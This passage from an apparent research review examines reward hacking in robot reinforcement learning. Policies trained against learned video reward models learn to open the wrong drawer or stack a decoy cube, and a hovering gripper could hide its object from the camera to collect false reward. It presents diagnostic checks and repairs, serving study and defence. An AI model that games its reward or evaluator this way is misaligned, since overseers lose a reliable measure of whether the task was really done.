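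The main measure, chosen before the first trial, was the difference in wrong-object failure rates between the two trained groups, which was 14.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). The three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9, 11 and 9 of their 40 trials, and the three true-outcome policies did so in 3, 5 and 4. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The improvement in success after Robometer training is less certain, since its interval of 6.7 ± 9.2 points includes zero.

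An earlier hardware test used one policy per reward, with 40 trials for each. The policy trained with Robometer had wrong-object failures in 37.5% of trials, compared with 17.5% for the policy trained on true outcomes. The difference is in the same direction, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

The Franka experiment shows that a physical robot can carry out a mistake its policy learned in simulation. It doesn't show a physical robot discovering the mistake, because Robometer scored only simulated images during training. But Robometer also scores wrong-object failures too highly on real video. In recordings of the initial policy's trials, it gave the 10 wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for the 13 successes and 0.01 for other failures.

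### Why the accuracy check passes

Developers normally test a reward model on recorded rollouts before training against it. One common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect reward model has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

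Robometer could barely distinguish opening the requested drawer from opening the wrong one. On the initial policy's 512 rollouts, its AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures alone, with an interval from about 0.45 to 0.63.

The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures together. If λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, then

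AUROC(S, F) = λ × AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(S, N)

The formula is exact because AUROC is the fraction of success-failure pairs that Robometer ranks correctly. The 88 successes and 424 failures make 37,312 pairs, of which 6,336 contain a wrong-object failure and 30,976 contain another kind of failure. Each group of pairs therefore counts toward the overall AUROC in proportion to its size.

Here λ = 72/424, or about 0.170, and the AUROC against other failures was 0.914. The formula then gives

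0.170 × 0.539 + 0.830 × 0.914 = 0.092 + 0.759 = 0.850

after rounding. Other failures contribute almost nine-tenths of the total. They are also easy to recognise, since most of them make little progress with any drawer.

The overall AUROC depends little on how well Robometer separates successes from wrong-object failures. If only the AUROC against those failures changed, the overall figure would be about 0.93 with every success ranked above every wrong-object failure, and still about 0.76 with every success ranked below. A developer who saw 0.76 might conclude that the reward model was imperfect but usable, even though it would score opening the wrong drawer above opening the right one every time.

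The second initial policy and the policies trained from it came closer to that extreme. Across 20,992 rollouts, the AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.813, but it was only 0.372 for separating successes from wrong-object failures, so Robometer usually scored wrong-drawer rollouts higher than successful ones. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

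Average error has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues evaluate reward models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error of the 22 models they tested, at 0.665 grades. If 2% of the test videos showed a robot using the wrong object, and a model gave all of them a 5 instead of a 1, this would add only 0.08 to its average error. A model could therefore make this mistake every time and still rank first.

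In simulated experiments on three other tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that accuracy on held-out recordings is a useful guide to how well training will work. The drawer results are consistent with this, because success rose under both reward models, but they show that a measure that predicts the success rate can miss a failure that becomes more common at the same time. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of failure would reveal the problem, but someone has to anticipate the failure and label examples of it.

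### The drawer is visible, but the word isn't matched to it

The wrong drawer is open in plain view, so this is a look-alike configuration rather than occlusion. Anyone who watched the video and knew the instruction could see the mistake, whereas OpenAI's evaluators could not see the mistake in their case.

Luo and colleagues tested where the error comes from by changing the instruction and keeping the images the same. They rescored 3,584 rollouts from the initial policy and six trained policies. The table shows Robometer's average success probability.

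| Instruction given to Robometer | Middle drawer opened (success) | Wrong-object failure (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer uses the instruction, since asking for a cup reduces every score to almost nothing. But asking for the top drawer widens the gap in favour of the middle drawer, when it should reverse the order of the two columns. RoboReward-8B makes the same mistake. When the instruction named the top drawer, it gave an average grade of 4.91 to rollouts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

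The researchers conclude that the models recognise the kind of task but don't connect the drawer's name with the right drawer. An occasional check by a person would be more effective here than it was for OpenAI's hand, as long as the person looked at which drawer had opened instead of relying on the rising success rate.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how common the problem is. The cabinet's drawers differ mainly in position, and the upper one starts partly open, which may make it easier to pull. A task with more distinct objects, such as a red cup and a blue bowl, might cause less confusion. The trained policies still failed in most rollouts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much more capable policy would keep opening the wrong drawer.

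### Generated videos in which no robot acts

In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that generate videos of robots from a written description. Here the policy is the video generator, and its actions are steps in producing the images. Two general-purpose models for judging generated video supplied the reward.

The paper presents four videos as high-scoring examples of reward hacking. In one, two robot arms are supposed to move a red can and a silver can to opposite sides of a tray, but blur, shadows or occlusion hide physical defects. The other three show almost no movement, an oversimplified background, and motion that breaks physical laws.

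Only two of the quoted scores are high, and both measure visual quality. The video of the cans scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality but only 0.35 for matching its description, and the video with the simplified background scored 0.80 for visual quality. The quoted scores for the other two are 2.76 and 3 out of 5, and the video with impossible motion received the lowest possible score for matching its description. Visual quality therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether a robot did its task, but this is a weaker finding than a reward model mistaking failure for success.

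It is also unclear how far training produced these defects. Li and colleagues report that the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training, and they don't count how often each defect appeared. A more basic difference from the drawer experiment is that a simulator can report how far a drawer has moved, whatever the camera shows, while a generated video contains only images, so nobody can measure the position of the blurred can.

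## How training decides which failures grow

Training against Robometer made the robot open both the right and the wrong drawer more often, even though Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula that needs only the initial policy's rollouts and their scores. They used it to predict the results of a cube-stacking experiment before training, and to develop a test for reward models and a way to repair the reward.

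### The best policy when change has a price

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces rollout τ, π(τ) the probability under the new policy, and r(τ) the rollout's score. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one, which is weak optimisation, and a small β lets the new policy move further from it to raise the score.

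The best policy multiplies each rollout's original probability by a factor that depends only on its score:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(τ) in the quantity to maximise cancels π₀ and leaves

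β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same answer with calculus, by setting the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to zero while holding the total probability at 1.

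The formula is much older than its use on robots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it as the Boltzmann distribution from statistical physics. The paper notes that control theorists derived it in the 2000s and that researchers tuning language models later largely rediscovered it.

The formula only approximates what training did in the main drawer experiment, because the algorithm limited the size of each update and didn't penalize total distance from the initial policy. The formula's predictions therefore need checking against measured outcomes.

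### Above-average outcomes grow

To get from single rollouts to outcomes such as "opened the wrong drawer", add up the new probabilities of all rollouts with that outcome. Under weak optimisation 1/β is small, so exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share of outcome c is approximately

new share = old share × (1 + (mean score of c − mean score of all rollouts)/β)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean, even if success scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

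On the drawer task, the initial policy's rollouts had a mean score of 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. The table uses each outcome's mean score in place of individual rollout scores and sets 1/β to 2.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
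| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

The value of 2 was chosen by hand to give roughly the right amount of change, so the match in the last row is not evidence for the formula. The other two rows are more informative, because the calculation keeps wrong-object failures above their original 14% at every value of 1/β up to about 50. These failures score so close to successes that both become more common unless optimisation is extreme. If wrong-object failures had averaged 0.18 like the other failures, the same calculation would give 34% successes and 11% wrong-object failures.

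Luo and colleagues did this more carefully. They reweighted each of the 512 initial rollouts by its own score and chose β so that the mean score rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer, the formula then gives increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

The formula predicts the size of changes less accurately in other settings. Starting from the second initial policy, training raised success by 8.4 points, while the formula predicted 4.1. With a reward from a classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels, training raised success by 15.9 points, while the formula predicted 33.3. The formula is much more reliable for predicting which outcomes grow than how much they grow.

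### When stronger optimisation lowers success

As β shrinks, being above average is no longer enough. The highest-scoring rollouts crowd out everything else, including rollouts that grew at first.

The second initial policy shows how this could happen, because Robometer gave its wrong-object failures a higher mean score (0.70) than its successes (0.63). The overall mean was 0.34, so the other failures averaged about 0.13. Applying the same simplified calculation at increasing strengths gives these shares:

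| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 6 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 50 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

The success rate almost doubles while there are still low-scoring failures to replace. Once those run out, wrong-object failures can grow only by replacing successes. If a developer stopped at 1/β = 6, the success rate would be the highest this reward can produce, but the robot would open the wrong drawer in half its attempts.

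Luo and colleagues observed the later stage in a separate set of experiments. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed sequences of random noise for the policy to start from. With so few choices, training could concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. Across 224 evaluation rollouts of five selectors trained with Robometer, successes fell from 43 to 15 and wrong-object failures rose from 41 to 187. Five selectors trained on the true outcome succeeded 173 times, so the 24 sequences did include good choices.

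The formula also predicted changes in the selectors' wrong-object failures, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes across 26 sets of results. Each set came from one drawer run, or from one stacking run evaluated with one decoy colour. Because the predictions used the measured gain in reward to set β, the comparison tested whether the formula could predict which outcomes the gain would come from, not how large it would be.

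### The failure that exploration finds first

The formula multiplies the initial policy's probabilities, so it matters how often each behaviour occurs before training. Suppose a robot exploring at random covers the object with its gripper in 1 episode of 20 and grasps it in 1 of 1,000. If the two look the same on camera, they get the same score. In 1,000 episodes, the robot will cover the object about 50 times and grasp it about once, so about 98% of the rewarded episodes are covers.

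Training multiplies the probability of both behaviours by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 50 to 1 however strong the optimisation. In the earlier hovering calculation, covering could score better on average because it never visibly fails. Here it dominates without that advantage, because it is easier to find.

Scoring grasps higher than covers would help them catch up, but more exploration alone would not. A batch of 126 episodes has an 88% chance of containing no grasp, and a batch fifty times larger would contain several, along with about 300 covers. If grasps scored 0.9 and covers 0.6, grasps would become as common as covers when exp(0.3/β) reached 50, which requires 1/β to be about 13.

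Rare success is a common problem in robot learning. In *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* (2026), which trains policies to cut simulated tofu, one run that started from a random policy ended with little more reward than a policy that did nothing. A run that used 64 parallel copies of the simulation reached an average return of about 328, and a policy that had first learned from demonstrations kept about 278. Demonstrations could also help against covering by making grasps common before the camera-based reward takes over.

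Because the formula multiplies the initial policy's probabilities, a behaviour that the policy never produces stays at zero probability at any β. Real training can still produce such a behaviour. It changes the numbers inside a network that the policy uses in every situation, so reinforcing one movement can alter others, and each round of training explores from wherever the last one ended. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, 2025) reports that a robot policy discovered patterns of behaviour during reinforcement learning that its previous training hadn't contained, a phenomenon the paper calls "pushcut". A policy could therefore learn to block the camera even if none of its initial rollouts did so, and the formula wouldn't predict it.

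### Three predictions about stacking cubes

Luo and colleagues worked out the drawer predictions for Robometer after training the policies. A simulated stacking task was a stronger test because they fixed its predictions in advance. The robot has to put the target, a bright red cube, on a wooden block, and a decoy cube lies nearby. The decoy is either blue or a near-red that is 90% of the way from that blue to the target's red.

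The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy, so it mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the cubes.

This changes what a wrong-object stack competes with. On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other rollout. In stacking, a policy that comes to prefer the decoy's position gives up the target's, so the relevant comparison is between wrong-object stacks and target stacks. With the near-red decoy, Robometer's mean scores were:

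| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Robometer scored the target only slightly above the decoy but gave noticeably higher scores to stacks from the second position. With the target in the first position, the decoy scored 0.67 and the target 0.55, so the researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common. They predicted no such increase with the cubes swapped, where the target scored 0.73 and the decoy 0.52.

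The third test kept the target in the first position but trained with near-red and blue decoys together. A blue decoy stacked from the second position scored only 0.17. The policy's choice of position hardly depended on the decoy's colour, so the researchers expected it to learn one position preference for both colours. Averaged over both colours, Robometer's scores were higher for the first position, where the target was.

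| Placement | Predicted growth | Wrong-object stacks before | After Robometer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | yes | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | no | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | no | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Success rose to 88% with the cubes swapped and to 84% with the mixed decoys. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong-object stacks in the first placement too, so the 69% came from Robometer's scores.

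But the predictions depended on knowing how the policy chose. With the cubes swapped, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all rollouts 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer would have predicted growth that didn't happen. In the mixed test, applying the formula separately to each colour would have predicted a fall in the target's share of stacks with the near-red decoy, but the share rose by 52 points. Luo and colleagues had measured the policy's preference for positions and included it in the prediction, but a developer with a messier policy might not know which rollouts compete.

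### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that developers can run before they train a policy:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

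The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The labels can come from a simulator's record or, on a physical robot, from a person who watches the videos. On the physical drawer, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all 120 trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

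The check gave the right answer in all nine experiments in which Luo and colleagues retrained the entire network that refines the noise into movements, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the nine experiments cover only two simulated tasks, and several start from the same policy.

The margin in step 4 is also a poor guide to how much damage to expect. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the overall mean with Robometer, 0.16 with RoboReward-8B, and 0.07 with the reward calculated from Robometer's progress estimates. Yet training on each of these rewards produced 9 to 10 points more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome. The rewards use different scales, and the training algorithm rescales them, so failing the check by even a small margin deserves attention.

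Passing is less reassuring if training will optimise the reward strongly. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high scores can reverse the direction in which a behaviour's share changes as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose that wrong-object failures on the drawer task scored 0.1 in 98% of cases and 0.98 in the remaining 2%. Their mean would be about 0.12, well below the overall mean of 0.25, so the reward would pass. Their share would fall from 14% to about 11% at 1/β = 2, but rise to 32% at 1/β = 10. Checking the top-scoring rollouts as well as the means would catch this, provided the sample was large enough to include some of the high-scoring failures.

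### Putting the other objects back

When a reward fails the check, gentler training only delays the rise in failures. From the second initial policy, wrong-object failures rose by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of Robometer training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Changing the instruction doesn't help either. If we subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", Robometer's errors make the difference higher for the wrong drawer than for the right one.

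A classifier trained on outcome labels did work. It gave the second initial policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. Using it as the reward in training raised success without increasing wrong-object failures. But it needed 384 labelled rollouts from this task, and the reason to use a general reward model is to avoid that kind of work.

Luo and colleagues propose a repair that needs no outcome labels. In a wrong-object failure, the score comes from the robot moving an object the instruction doesn't mention, so they remove that movement from the images. After each rollout, the program loads the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It returns every unnamed object to its starting pose, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with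 the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show it beside the upper drawer with both drawers closed.

On the initial drawer policy, this cut the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused the most trouble, wrong-object stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01. Both rewards now passed the check.

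Training confirmed the improvement. In that stacking placement, success rose from 19% to 82% over three runs, with no wrong-object stacks. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, about the same as training on the true outcome. On the physical robot, these drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. The researchers ran these trials after the others instead of interleaving them, so a change in the set-up could have contributed to the difference.

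As a control, the researchers rendered the frames a second time without moving anything back, in case re-rendering alone changed Robometer's scores. The three stacking runs trained this way ended with 47, 88 and 91 wrong-object stacks out of 128, so the effect came from returning the objects to their places.

They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training with this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512. Re-rendering doesn't penalize such nudges, but it would also give full reward to a robot that knocked over a cup while opening the right drawer, because the re-rendered frames would all show the cup upright.

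The method depends on a simulator during training because a program can't rewind a physical cabinet and photograph it with one drawer pushed back in. The method also requires identifying which objects the instruction names, which is simple for three drawers and harder for an instruction such as "tidy the table".

### Whether the check would catch a hidden object

Luo and colleagues tested the check only on wrong-object failures, which happen in plain view. The formula applies to any behaviour the initial policy produces, so in principle a developer could add a category for rollouts in which the gripper hides the object and compare its mean score with the rest. If hovering scored as well as grasping, its mean score would be far higher than the overall mean for a policy that mostly misses.

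Labelling and sampling would both be harder than they were for drawers. A person labelling videos from the reward camera could mistake a hover for a grasp, as OpenAI's evaluators did, so the labels would have to come from a simulator or another viewpoint. The sample would also have to include the hover. If it occurs once in 1,000 rollouts, a sample of 512 has a 60% chance of containing none.

The re-rendering that Luo and colleagues describe would not fix the reward. It leaves the robot where the rollout ended, so the gripper would still be in front of the ball, and there would be no other object to put back. A simulator could instead render the scene from another side or without the gripper. However, a reward model might score a scene without a gripper unpredictably, and nobody has reported testing either approach against a policy that hides its object.

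Adding cameras is the more obvious remedy, but how a program combines their scores matters. *RMTL* (2026) scores each scene from six viewpoints and uses the average as the reward, partly because the gripper may hide a cube from one of them. Suppose a hover scores 0.9 from one camera and 0.1 from the other five, for an average of 0.23, while misses score 0.1 from every camera and grasps score 0.9. With the frequencies from the exploration example, the overall mean is about 0.11, so hovering would still grow under weak optimisation. Unlike with a single camera, though, grasps now score higher than hovers and would become more common than them once 1/β reached about 6.

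It may be better for the model to process the camera views together than to average separate estimates. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer to estimate progress on simulated tasks, including a stacking task where a cube behind another can look as if it is on top. On that task, averaging the estimates from two cameras was no more accurate than using one, with a typical error of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that processed both views together and was given each camera's position had an error of about 0.05.

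*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports a similar benefit on recordings of physical robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desktop. Its reward model's accuracy at detecting whether the task was complete was 83.9% with one view and 92.8% with several. Both comparisons measure accuracy on recorded attempts. Tu and colleagues haven't trained a policy on their model's scores, and they say their results don't establish that it detects failures reliably.

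## What has been reported from training on physical robots

Luo and colleagues trained their drawer policies in simulation and only tested them on a physical Franka arm, so the arm repeated a mistake learned in simulation. Reinforcement learning on a physical robot is slower, and someone usually has to stand by to reset the scene. Few detailed accounts describe such training with general reward models, but in one, false positives reinforced the wrong behaviour on the robot.

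### Two tasks on a WidowX arm

Lee and colleagues used their reward model, RoboReward 8B, to train a WidowX 250, a robot arm with six joints. One task was to pick up a toy monkey and move it onto a yellow towel, and the other was to pull out a drawer. Training started from a diffusion policy that had learned from recordings of other tasks. Reinforcement learning left this policy's network unchanged and only trained the choice of random noise it starts from.

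The robot received its reward at the end of each attempt. In one condition, a person gave 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. In the other two, a model graded the video from 1 to 5. One used RoboReward 8B, and the other used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. Neither model had extra training on these tasks. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 attempts of the maximum length. The table shows the success rate over 20 trials.

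| Reward during training | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly helped on both tasks, but it is less certain that it was worse than a person. On the monkey task, RoboReward led to 10 successes and the person to 15, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 19% of the time. They would differ by at least as much as RoboReward and Gemini did on the same task about 1% of the time.

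These results provide little evidence about RoboReward's known weakness. The drawer scene contained one box with one handle, so the robot had no wrong drawer to open. Lee and colleagues also report only success rates for the trained policies, which could hide an increase in wrong-object failures. On Luo and colleagues' simulated cabinet, success and wrong-object failures both rose under the same reward model.

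In one recording that Lee and colleagues examined, the gripper misses the handle and ends up to its right with the drawer still closed, but Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5. Wan and colleagues cite this false positive in their survey. In another, the drawer opens, but Gemini gave the attempt a 2. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the first video, its description included fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence.

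The third recording comes closest to a viewpoint trick. It ends with the gripper holding the monkey above the towel, and Gemini again gave 5 out of 5. From a single camera, a toy held just above a towel can look much like a toy lying on it. Lee and colleagues call the hovering obvious in their caption but describe the final frame as ambiguous in their discussion.

The policy trained on Gemini's grades failed in 18 of its 20 monkey trials. Lee and colleagues don't describe those failures, so it is unclear whether most ended with the toy held over the towel, which would be a perception shortcut learned on a physical robot. They attribute part of the gap between the models and the human labeller to false rewards. That is plausible, but a policy can also fail because its reward gives it too little guidance.

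### False positives that reinforced the wrong behaviour

Liang and colleagues give the clearest report of harm from false positives on physical robots. They compared their own reward model, Robometer, with the smaller RoboReward 4B. They trained a robot arm, starting from π₀, a general-purpose robot policy. The reward model scored each attempt and determined when it had succeeded and should end. A person only had to reset the scene.

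On a single-stage task, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, or 10,000 steps. Training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward "frequently" gave the maximum score when the robot did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores ended attempts too early and reinforced incorrect behaviour.

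Letting the reward model end the attempt makes such an error worse. If the robot picks up the wrong object first, it gets full reward and the attempt ends before it can put the object down and reach for the right one. The quickest way to collect reward is then to grasp whichever object is easiest to pick up.

A second task had two stages, and the reward model determined when the robot moved from one to the next. Training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, but training with RoboReward left it at 20%. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to inaccurate rewards and unreliable transitions between stages. If the reward model wrongly marks the first stage as complete, the robot moves on, and the attempt fails even if the robot performs the second stage perfectly.

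This is good evidence that false positives can misdirect training on a physical robot, since the researchers saw it happen. It doesn't show how much of the gap the false positives caused. RoboReward gives each attempt one of five grades, while Robometer estimates progress at every frame, so Robometer also provides more guidance on failed attempts that don't fool the reward model. The paper's main text reports success rates but not how often the robot handled the wrong object before and after training. On the single-stage task, each success rate comes from 20 trials, and a gap as large as 17 successes to 11 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

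Liang and colleagues also report that the robot trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. This seems to conflict with the simulated cabinet, where Robometer rewarded opening the wrong drawer. The most likely reason is that Robometer distinguishes different kinds of object more easily than it distinguishes an upper drawer from a middle one.

### Selecting from recorded attempts

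*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also combines a reward model with physical robots, but its reinforcement learning took place entirely in a simulator, ManiSkill3. The best reward model raised success there from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's own reward.

On hardware, the researchers used the scores to choose which recordings the policy would imitate. The initial policy made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the reward model scored them. The researchers duplicated the best recordings, shortened some others to end soon after their highest score, and discarded the worst. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting set. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with scores from Qwen3-VL, the general vision-language model they had built their reward model from. The table shows the success rates over 60 trials.

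| Task | Initial policy | Selected with Qwen3-VL | Selected with the new reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Selecting recordings by Qwen3-VL's scores reduced the number of successful trials on the drawer task from 28 to 11, so poor scoring can damage a physical robot's policy after a single round of selection. But selection from 60 recordings is a much weaker test of a reward than reinforcement learning is. Selection doesn't let the policy try movements and exaggerate the ones that score well, so the policy has little opportunity to develop a pose that none of the recordings contains.

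Wu and colleagues score an attempt by rating up to ten of its frames and averaging the three highest ratings. They chose this over rating only the last frame partly because the object may be hidden at the end. For example, if a robot puts the giraffe in the bowl and then blocks the view with its arm, the last frame might get 0.3 while three earlier ones get 0.9, and the attempt still scores 0.9.

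The rule protects real successes but also allows some false positives. If the robot carries the giraffe over the bowl, gets 0.9 for three frames, and then drops it on the table, the rating falls to 0.3 but the attempt still scores 0.9. A policy trained repeatedly against this score would only have to look successful in three of the sampled frames.

### Guarding a classifier against false positives

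Robots that learn one task at a time often use a success classifier instead of a general reward model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL that does this for tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. (They are a different team from the one that ran the drawer experiments.)

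An operator first steers the robot by hand through successes and failures to collect training images for the classifier. Collecting the typical set of about 200 success examples and 1,000 failure examples takes around five minutes. The trained classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on separate test data. If it produces too many false positives or false negatives, the researchers collect more examples of the kind it gets wrong. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning begins, using the classifier's yes-or-no output as the reward.

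The rewards from a classifier with 95% accuracy are least reliable at the start of training, when the robot rarely succeeds and the policy has the most to learn from them. Suppose the classifier misjudges 5% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones, and the robot succeeds in 5 of its first 100 attempts. On average, the classifier will accept 4.75 of the 5 successes and 4.75 of the 95 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures. Once the robot succeeds half the time, only 5% of rewarded attempts are failures.

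Demonstrations help with this because they give the policy real successes to learn from before its own attempts produce many. The operator watches the training and can take control with a 3D mouse whenever the robot gets into a bad state or stuck in a habit it would take a long time to leave. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves.

A robot that hovered in front of its object for a false reward would be stuck in this sense. An operator standing beside it would see the problem because they view the scene from a different angle than the camera. The operator could take over and demonstrate a better action, but the classifier would still reward the hover. To remove that reward, someone has to add images of the hover to the failure examples and retrain the classifier.

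The choice of cameras may also help, because an arm that blocks a camera beside the workspace doesn't block one on its own wrist. HIL-SERL's classifiers use images from wrist cameras, side cameras, or both. The researchers give other reasons for their choice. They prefer wrist cameras because these help the policy cope with objects in new positions, and they add side cameras when the wrist view is incomplete.

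The final policies evidently did the tasks. Luo and colleagues report a 100% success rate on all twelve separately trained tasks, compared with an average of about 50% for policies trained only to imitate the same amount of human data. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. After the robot had assembled parts of a computer, the computer booted, which no camera angle can fake. These results rule out exploitation of the classifiers by the finished policies, but they don't show how many false positives the researchers had to remove along the way.

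*EvoHIL* (2026) adds stricter rules to this kind of training, giving a reward only when the classifier's output stays above a high threshold for several frames in a row. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of frames at random, a failed attempt of 100 frames would have a 63% chance of at least one false positive. Requiring three in a row would cut the chance of a false reward to about 0.01%.

This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is reasonable for flickering images but wrong for a robot that holds a misleading pose. A pose that fools the classifier in one frame will probably fool it in the next ten, and the policy can learn to hold still.

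The other rule in *EvoHIL* deals with such a pose more directly. The classifier keeps learning during training, but an image becomes an example of success only if a person confirms it. If the classifier triggers a reward and nobody confirms the success, the image counts as a failure in later training, so the false positive should lose its high rating. Real successes that the person forgets to confirm also count as failures. The classifier will therefore tend to underrate success, which *EvoHIL* treats as less harmful than false positives.

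The method assumes that the person's confirmations are correct, which is more likely if the person looks at the object itself and not at the classifier's camera feed.

### No account of a blocked camera

None of these accounts describes a physical robot that learned to put its arm between the camera and the object, but they cover only a few systems, so they are weak evidence that it has never happened. Physical robots did exploit their reward models in the 2019 reward-sketching project. It is unclear whether the failed Sawyer policies of the same year also exploited theirs.

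Wan and colleagues, whose literature search closed in early July 2026, call research on optimising robot policies against learned scores "largely undeveloped". Each reward model's own authors report how well it resists exploitation, and no shared test allows a fair comparison of the models.

In three published comparisons, each team ranked its own reward model first. Lee and colleagues found RoboReward more accurate than 21 other models, and Liang and colleagues found Robometer better than RoboReward. In Wu and colleagues' simulated tasks, their own model reached 58.9%, Robometer 57.4% and RoboReward 8B 53.4%, which was below the initial policy's 55.6%. This can happen without bias, because people naturally develop a model on the kinds of task they later test, but it means that a model's weaknesses tend to be reported in someone else's paper. For example, Liang and colleagues reported that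 RoboReward gave high scores for wrong objects, and *CriticHack* then found the same error in Robometer.

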